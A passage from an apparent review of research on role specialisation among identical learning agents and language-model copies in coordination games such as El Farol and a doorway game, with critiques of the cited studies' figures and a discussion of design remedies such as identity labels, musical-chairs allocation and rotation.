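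The other definition compares an agent's skills with its tastes. With tastes drawn as in this study, agents whose skills stayed equal would average about 0.84. A score of 0.972 would then be evidence that agents specialised, but only in line with the tastes the program had randomly assigned them. When Ji and colleagues repeated the simulation with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the score was 0.833, close to the 0.84 this definition gives for agents that don't specialise.

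Ji and colleagues also removed the parts of the program that handle emotions, moral judgements and social identity. The DeepSeek agents' score stayed about the same, at 0.979, and the researchers conclude that stable specialisation comes largely from the language model itself. But they left in the random tastes and the growth of skills, either of which could produce the same result.

In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, Liu (2026) gives each agent the same starting table of probabilities for moving between states such as calm, alert and impulsive. After acting, an agent reflects on what happened. When a built-in mechanism uses the reflection to change the table, the agents develop distinct and stable tables. They don't in a control where the program only stores the reflection, so the differences depend on this mechanism.

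This prototype contains no language model. The lasting difference between its agents is in a private table that experience can change, much as it is for the Q-learners at the bar. A program can add such a table to copies of a language model, but the disposition then comes from the combined system, and the copies wouldn't develop it without the table.

### Three types at a bar

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) placed language models in small versions of the El Farol problem. They ran 43 games of 30 to 100 rounds with groups of three or four agents. Each round, every agent decided whether to request one unit of a limited resource. An agent won a point for requesting when there was enough for everyone who asked, or for staying out when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point.

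The runs contained 154 agents in total. Mori and Johnson used a clustering algorithm to sort them by measures such as how often they made requests and how long they went without the resource:

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which they made a request |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 85% |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 59% |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20% |

The names are somewhat misleading, since the opportunistic agents made the most requests. The algorithm was set to find three clusters, so it would have returned three even if the agents had varied smoothly. The clusters were only moderately distinct by a standard measure of separation.

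The study can't show that identical agents diverged, because its agents differed from the start. They came from six models by three companies, and most types of prompt described a personality. An agent might read that it was cautious and disliked crowds, or that it was optimistic and expected the bar to be quiet. The agents' behavior largely matched these descriptions, with 58% of the cautious agents becoming conservative and 73% of the optimists becoming opportunistic. Agents without a description most often became aggressive, but they too came from different models.

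The groups coordinated worse than a random baseline. Mori and Johnson compared groups of four agents, sharing a capacity of two units, with a baseline in which each agent makes a request at random half the time. The baseline exceeds the capacity when three or four agents make requests, which happens in 31.25% of rounds. Groups of smaller models exceeded it in 53.8% of rounds and groups of larger models in 72.5%.

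Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models reason alike, so their requests become synchronised. But a shared tendency to make requests is enough to explain the figure. Four agents that each independently made requests 74% of the time would also exceed the capacity in about 72.5% of rounds. Not making a request would then have won in most rounds, so agents that learned well from their rewards should have made fewer requests.

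The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak because the runs also differed in personality prompts and in how the program added randomness, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge. Personality prompts alone can have a large effect. In groups of three large-model agents sharing one unit, overload ranged from 25% when all were cautious to 89% when all were optimists.

The results by type also seem to conflict with the overload rate. Mori and Johnson report that 19 of 20 large-model agents in groups of four were aggressive. If these were the runs with 72.5% overload, the agents must have made a request during an overload in at least 54% of all rounds on average, because every overload involves at least three of the four agents. But all 42 aggressive agents averaged 21%. Even if the other 23 had never done so, the 19 would have averaged only about 46%.

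### Copies that choose alike

When copies have the same prompt, the more common problem is that they don't diverge. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this the symmetry trap in *Theory of Scene*. In their test, two copies of a Qwen model have ten steps to collect eight targets without communicating. In the dividing version, neither copy gets a target if both choose it at the same step. In the meeting version, they collect a target only if both choose it.

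Yuan and colleagues prompted each copy to work out how the team should divide the task. When both copies had the same description, they completed the dividing version in 0.7% of episodes at temperature 0 and in 11.3% at temperature 1. They always succeeded in the meeting version. Calling one copy the leader and the other the follower raised success in the dividing version to at least 99%.

Yuan and colleagues prove that two agents drawing from the same probabilities collide least often when they choose evenly among the targets. Even then, the agents collide one time in eight when eight targets are left, so Yuan and colleagues regard randomness as unreliable. In this task, however, two programs that each picked a remaining target with equal probability would finish within ten steps about 98% of the time.

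Even at a temperature of 1, the copies favoured the same targets and collided, so they did far worse. Like the doorway agent with a large value gap, a language model can prefer one option so strongly that sampling rarely changes its choice.

Thinking about the other agent helps only partly, because the other agent is a copy that reasons the same way. If one copy expects its partner to take the red ball and switches to blue, the partner may also switch to blue. Copies predicted their partner's choice correctly only about 30% of the time in the dividing version, compared with more than 90% in the meeting version.

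A trivial change to the prompt had a much larger effect. Yuan and colleagues showed one copy the list of targets in reverse order. In this comparison, the copies had leader and follower labels and a temperature of 0.7, but not the special prompt:

| What the copies did | Order of the list | Success when they had to divide | Success when they had to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned about the scene | Same | 41% | 97% |
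| Reasoned about the scene | Reversed for one copy | 95% | 0% |
| Predicted the partner's choice | Same | 73% | 87% |
| Predicted the partner's choice | Reversed for one copy | 85% | 1% |

Both copies tended to take the first target on their own lists. They chose different targets because their lists began with different ones, so swapping the lists would have swapped their choices. Someone who saw only the choices might wrongly conclude that the copies had different preferences.

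In games that reward matching, copies adopt each other's choices. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) studied groups of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in networks where each agent had three neighbours. In each round, two neighbours each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points each if they matched and losing 50 each if they didn't. Without any history, the model chose almost evenly among the letters, so a group's convention had to come from its interactions.

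Across 432 runs, the agents' choices fitted a simple rule called fictitious play, in which an agent expects its partner to act as partners have recently acted and chooses the best response. In a matching game, this rule makes a letter more popular the more often agents meet it. At the bar, it could have the opposite effect. Copies that read the same attendance record would expect the same crowd, so they would all go or all stay at home.

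Conformity doesn't always spread through the whole group. More letters remained in use in networks with tight local clusters or long paths between agents than in well-mixed networks. So agents with the same weights and instructions could follow different conventions, depending on which agents they had interacted with.

Longer memory slowed settling in the well-mixed networks and sped it up in the clustered ones, where a division could become fixed sooner. The longest memory held only ten meetings, while an agent took part in about 200 in a full run. By the end, an agent had no record of how its habit began, and the habit lasted only if recent meetings supported it. If a researcher moved the agent to neighbours that used another letter, it would lose its entire record of the old group within ten meetings.

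## How can a designer prevent, assign or share out the roles?

Splitting into roles raises the average reward at the doorway but lowers it in Murphy's version of Chicken, and at the bar it leaves one agent losing permanently. A designer may therefore want to prevent roles in one system and assign them in another.

### Keeping the agents alike

Parameter sharing means training several agents as copies of one network, so every update applies to all of them and their policies stay identical. But the copies can still act differently if their inputs differ. To keep them alike, the designer also has to leave out identity labels, the inputs that indicate which agent the network is controlling.

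Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022), in *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in a broad class of shared networks whose agents exchange messages, two agents get the same output if they observe the same things and hold equivalent positions in the communication network. Such agents can divide a task only by luck. At the doorway, they settle at insisting half the time and earn 1.5 each.

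The effect on learning itself is less clear. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a single goal on a square grid and counted a trial as a success only if every agent arrived. Despite the word "Independent" in the title, the agents shared one network and one store of experiences, and each agent's input included an identity label. With labels, teams coordinated on small, sparsely populated grids but failed on large or crowded ones. Without labels, the success rate stayed flat however crowded the grid was, and teams no longer coordinated even on the small, sparse grids. The learning signal (the gradient that sets the size and direction of each update) was often several times larger than with labels.

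Yamaguchi argues that agents with one policy all push the network in the same direction, so small disturbances add up instead of cancelling. That may be right, but it assumes that agents without labels are fully interchangeable, and agents in different places can still observe different things. Yamaguchi measured team success and training errors, not the habits of individual agents, so the experiment shows that removing labels can harm a team, but not that the labelled agents had lasting roles.

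More exploration keeps agents alike even if they have separate networks, as long as the temperature stays above the critical value. It also makes their actions more random. In Murphy's Chicken, two drivers just above the critical temperature stay on course about 42% of the time and get an average payoff of about 4.2 each, less than the 4.67 of the random equilibrium or the 4.5 that an unequal pair averages. At the bar, a designer would have to raise the temperature a long way, because groups at temperatures between 0.24 and about 5 can do worse than coin tossers.

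### Coordinating without roles

Some learners coordinate without dividing into stubborn groups. In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues describe a minority game by Rao, Han and Xu in which agents use a modified form of REINFORCE, a method that adjusts an agent's action probabilities directly, without value estimates. The modified version uses only past rewards, with no estimate of future ones. Each agent's behaviour looks nearly random, but volatility stays low because the agents' choices are weakly anticorrelated, meaning that when one goes to the bar, another is slightly less likely to go.

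A very weak link is enough in a crowd. If each of N agents goes half the time, and c is the average correlation between two agents' choices, then

volatility = ¼ [ 1 + (N − 1) c ]

With 101 agents, a correlation of −0.005 between each pair halves the volatility from 0.25 to 0.125. Someone who watched only two of the agents would need about 160,000 rounds to distinguish that correlation from zero with 95% confidence.

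The agents can't be tossing fair coins in every round, though. If they make separate random draws, volatility can't fall below the average of p(1 − p), where p is an agent's probability of going in that round. A volatility of 0.125 therefore requires probabilities of about 85% or 15% in a typical round. To look random over a long period, the agents must keep changing which way they lean. So they probably have firm preferences that don't last, and these don't count as dispositions under the definition used here.

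It's hard to say which feature of the learning rule prevents the split. Adjusting probabilities directly can't be enough, because PPO does that too, and all 300 populations that Rachum and colleagues trained with it formed hierarchies. The games also differ, and the evidence for coordination without roles comes from simulations of one toy model. A designer who wants this outcome would have to test the rule on the actual task, with enough runs to catch rare splits.

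### Giving each agent a label

When a task needs different roles, identity labels are the simplest remedy. Morris and colleagues tested them in Drone Scatter, a task in which four simulated drones that share a network search a featureless field for a hidden target. The drones have no GPS, see only what is directly beneath them, and earn rewards for spreading out.

The researchers compared unlabelled drones with drones that had labels and with drones that received random numbers as extra inputs. They used five methods of communication and tested each team in two ways, either drawing actions at random from the policy or always taking the most probable action. These are the averages over the five methods:

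| Extra input | Steps taken, random draws | Steps taken, most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 13.6 |
| Random numbers | 12.4 | 12.3 |
| Identity labels | 10.4 | 10.6 |

Drones that moved entirely at random took 17.4 steps. Labels helped with every method, and they worked equally well whether or not the drones drew their actions at random.

Unlabelled drones did better with random draws than without them. Each drone observes its own last action and has a memory. Once two drones draw different actions, their memories differ, and the shared network can treat them differently from then on. So parameter sharing without labels doesn't reliably keep agents alike if they have memories.

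Labels can make learning harder because a network may have to learn that the numbering is arbitrary, and ten agents can be numbered in 3,628,800 ways. In a task where robots push boxes together, labelled teams were usually less stable than teams with a modest amount of random input. Morris and colleagues suspect that the networks relied too much on particular labels. At a simulated traffic junction, labels reduced one method's success rate from 97% to 80%. Random inputs can do more damage than labels. When they made up three quarters of what the agents observed, the same method's success rate at catching prey fell from 95% to 45%.

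For copies of a language model, a label can be a job description. In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, such as a data engineer. All of them run on the same weights, so only their prompts and accumulated text differ. On a test of mathematical proofs, the organisation scored 39.0% and a single agent 23.8%. But most of the benefit wasn't due to roles, because across the benchmarks, a single agent that could write as much text as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of the gain, though it took about three times as long.

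### Drawing lots

A random number doesn't help identical agents without labels settle their roles if they all see the same one. If both agents at the doorway watch the same coin and follow the rule "insist on heads, give way on tails", they will either both insist or both give way. The rule "on heads, the agent on the left insists" would work, but only because it uses a difference that the agents already know about. Zhang, Combes and Yang (2026) make the general point in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* that identical agents that apply the same rule to the same number get the same answer.

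Private random numbers do separate agents, but two agents may draw the same one, and they need some way to find out. "Musical chairs" solves both problems. Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015), in *Multi-Player Bandits*, introduced it for radio devices that share a set of channels and can't talk to each other beforehand. In the version that *Multi-Agent Lipschitz Bandits* (2026) describes, there are as many places as agents, and nobody can see which are free:

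1. Every agent without a place picks one at random.
2. If an agent is alone there, it keeps the place from then on.
3. If it meets another agent, it tries again in the next round.

At the doorway the two places are "insist" and "give way". The agents draw different places half the time, so they settle in two rounds on average, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of not settling within ten. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for two agents and two places with perfectly reliable signals, no other method makes the chance of failure shrink faster. Larger groups take longer because the last agent has more places to search. With 100 places, it has a 1% chance per round of finding the free one, so it needs 100 rounds on average.

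The method depends on agents being able to tell from their rewards whether they made the same choice. They can do this at the doorway, because an agent that gives way gets 1 if the other insists and 2 if both give way. If a lone agent sometimes gets no reward, it may leave a place that was free, but this only slows the process. If agents that share a place sometimes get a reward, two of them may both settle there, so they need to collect evidence over many rounds. Zhang and colleagues show that identical agents can't separate at all if sharing a place looks exactly like having it alone.

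Once every agent has a different number, a fixed rule can use the numbers to assign any mix of roles. At the bar, agents 1 to 50 could go, 51 to 100 could stay at home, and 101 could toss a coin. The designer would need to add a way to detect duplicate numbers, since attendance alone doesn't reveal them. The draw is fair in that every agent has the same chance of each role, but whoever draws 101 loses every round afterwards.

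### Unequal learning speeds

A difference in learning speed can also decide who gets which role. Suppose the two doorway agents follow the replicator equation, but one learns at speed a and the other at speed b:

x′ = a x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

y′ = b y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

Suppose both learners start by insisting 90% of the time. Each does better by giving way, so both insist less often. The faster learner drops below 50% while the slower one is still above it. From then on, the slower learner does better by insisting, so its probability of insisting rises again and it ends up as the one that insists.

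If both agents start by insisting only 10% of the time, both insist more often as they learn, and the faster learner passes 50% first. The slower learner then does better by giving way, so the faster one ends up insisting.

Speed can even overcome a difference in the starting positions. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives the boundary between the two outcomes:

4x(1 − x) = [ 4y(1 − y) ]^(a/b)

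If the agent with probability y learns twice as fast, a/b is ½. If that agent starts at 0.9, the right-hand side is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6, and the boundary is at x = 0.82. The slower agent then ends up insisting if it starts anywhere above 0.82, even though its partner starts at 0.9. If the faster agent starts at 0.1 instead, the slower one has to start above 0.18 to end up insisting.

A similar effect appears in biology. Bergstrom and Lachmann's *The Red King Effect* reports that when species benefit each other, the slower-evolving one tends to gain the larger share of the benefits. The name plays on the Red Queen theory, in which fast evolution is an advantage. As at the doorway, the slower side doesn't always do better. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) shows in a model that the advantage can pass from one side to the other when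 the species have unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners, or when the model includes a system of rewards.

Learning speed is an awkward tool for assigning roles. Two Q-learners whose estimates all start at zero begin at exactly 50%, where neither has an advantage under the smooth equations. A designer who can set the starting preferences could instead make one agent more insistent than the other. The effect matters more when it is unintended, because agents with different learning rates aren't interchangeable even if they are otherwise identical.

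### Rewarding variety

Another approach is to reward agents for being different and let them find the roles themselves. Jiang and Lu (2021), in *The Emergence of Individuality*, train a classifier, a network that guesses which agent made a given observation. Agent i then receives

r + α p(i | o)

where r is the team's reward, p(i | o) is the probability that the classifier assigns to agent i after observation o, and α here sets the size of the bonus.

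Suppose one agent takes the left corridor 60% of the time and another takes it 40%. The classifier learns that an observation from the left corridor has a 60% chance of coming from the first agent. That agent gets a bonus of 0.6α on the left and 0.4α on the right, and the second agent gets the reverse. Each agent gets a larger bonus for doing what it already does more often, so the difference between them grows. The game itself produced this feedback in the doorway example, but here the bonus produces it, even in tasks where the reward alone would make the agents alike.

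If the agents behave identically, the classifier can do no better than chance and the bonus is the same everywhere. Jiang and Lu therefore add two terms to the classifier's training. One favours similar predictions for consecutive observations on an agent's path, and the other favours confident predictions.

In a test maze, four agents had to collect dots from four rooms. With a standard method, three agents went to the same room. With the bonus and both extra terms, each agent went to a different room. Starting all four agents with the same weights made the bonus much less effective without the extra terms, but hardly changed the result with them. These results come from five runs per setting, so they don't show how often the method fails.

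The bonus rewards agents for being recognisable, which may not help the team. When Jiang and Lu made it too large, the team's reward fell. In simulated battles and football, they reduced the bonus to zero during training. The method also fails if all agents see the same complete picture, because the classifier can't tell them apart. If the observation contains an identity label, the classifier can identify agents from the label alone, so they get the bonus without acting differently.

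### When variety is worth paying for

Amir and colleagues offer a test for whether a team needs variety. It depends on how a task's score changes when two agents start with equal effort on the task and some effort is shifted from one to the other. If such shifts always raise the score, and every improvement in a task score raises the team's reward, a team of different agents can beat any team of identical ones. The exception is when the best plan for identical agents puts all their effort into a single task. If such shifts never raise the score, variety brings no gain.

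The result also depends on whether agents can divide their effort. For four agents and four tasks, the theory gives these advantages for the best team of different agents over the best team of identical ones, when the highest possible reward is 1:

| Score for a task | Team's reward | Effort can be divided | Each agent picks one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effort | Lowest score | 0.75 | 1 |
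| Highest effort | Average score | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average effort | Lowest score | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average effort | Average score | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest effort | Any of these | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows why the choice of actions matters. Identical agents that can divide their effort split it equally among the four tasks. If each agent has to pick a single task, they all pick the same one and the other three score zero. Trained networks reproduced the predicted gains in this game, over nine seeds.

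A shared network can produce variety if its agents receive different inputs, such as labels. Separate networks each learn from less data than a shared one would. In a navigation task, some teams with separate networks scored lower than teams with a shared network. Where the test predicts no gain, a designer has little reason to use separate networks.

### Taking turns

If one role is much worse than the others, agents can take turns in it. To do this, they need different numbers and a common clock. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives the usual rule: when agent 1 is in place k, agent j is in place k + j − 1, returning to the first place after the last. Agents then move through all the places without colliding. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information* (2021) uses musical chairs to assign the numbers, then rotates the agents this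 way.

Suppose 50 agents with consecutive numbers go to the bar each round, and the block moves on by one number each time. Exactly 50 agents win every round, as in the optimum that the Q-learners found, and over 101 rounds every agent wins 50 times. In the learned arrangement, agent 71 never wins and the other hundred win 50.5 times on average over the same period. Rotation therefore gives agent 71 fifty more wins and takes an average of half a win from each of the others.

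So the fair schedule doesn't reduce the group's total reward here, but independent learners wouldn't keep to it. An agent whose turn it is to stay at home gets 0, and it would also get 0 if it went, because it would make the bar too full. Since its rewards don't favour staying at home, its preference for doing so would fade. The designer would have to enforce the schedule or reward agents for keeping to it. At the doorway, taking turns needs no enforcement, because an agent that insists out of turn gets 0 instead of 1, and one that gives way out of turn gets 2 instead of 3.

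Learners could also share the burden roughly, without numbers. Suppose the doorway agents see a public signal with 100 equally likely values before each meeting, and each agent keeps a separate table row for each value. The signal doesn't distinguish the agents, but chance decides separately in each row which one learns to insist. Each agent would typically end up insisting in 45 to 55 of the 100 rows. This relies on tables, because an agent using a deep network that learns early to insist for a few signal values might become more insistent for all of them.

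Rotation requires every agent to learn every role, which is a drawback when roles take skill. It's also pointless in Murphy's Chicken, where each driver averages 4.5 by taking turns and 4.67 in the random equilibrium.

Efficiency and fairness can conflict more sharply when agents learn in different ways. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation*, studied a mix of 301 agents, some of them Q-learners and the rest using the fixed strategy tables of the original minority game. As the share of agents with fixed tables rose, volatility fell, then suddenly jumped at a certain share. Some of the Q-learners had learned to follow recent trends in which side was winning. They reduced volatility by keeping either side from staying underused for long, but they earned less because they chose the losing side whenever the trend reversed. A designer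 who looked only at volatility would miss these lower earnings.

### Removing, copying and replacing agents

Removing the agent with the worst role may not remove the role. Without agent 71, 50 agents would always go to the bar and 50 would always stay at home. If 50 people at the bar is not too many, as in the version with 100 agents, those who go would win every round and those at home would never win. The preferences of those at home would then fade until some of them began to go. The remaining agents would probably end up like the 100 that learned this game from scratch, with a new permanent loser who had previously won half the time.

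Copying the most successful agent can lead to worse results. In a settled pair at the doorway, the agent that insists earns more, but two copies of it with learning switched off would collide every time. At the bar, 101 copies of any regular would all go on the same nights, and nobody would win. Copying a whole team and keeping its members together is safer.

Replacing a stubborn agent with an untrained one usually restores the old pattern, much as newcomers to Rachum and colleagues' populations learned the existing order. To change the roles, a designer has to retrain both agents or change the rewards. This persistence is useful when a team has to keep working after a breakdown.

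Agents with assigned roles need a rule for filling vacancies. Rosenski and colleagues designed a second version of musical chairs for agents that come and go. The total reward lost through learning and collisions keeps growing in this version, though more slowly than the number of rounds, while in the original it stays below a fixed limit with high probability. In Zarov and colleagues' organisations, the chief executive can dismiss a specialist at any time and hire another with the same job description. The new agent gets the role immediately but has to recover its predecessor's experience from messages and shared files.
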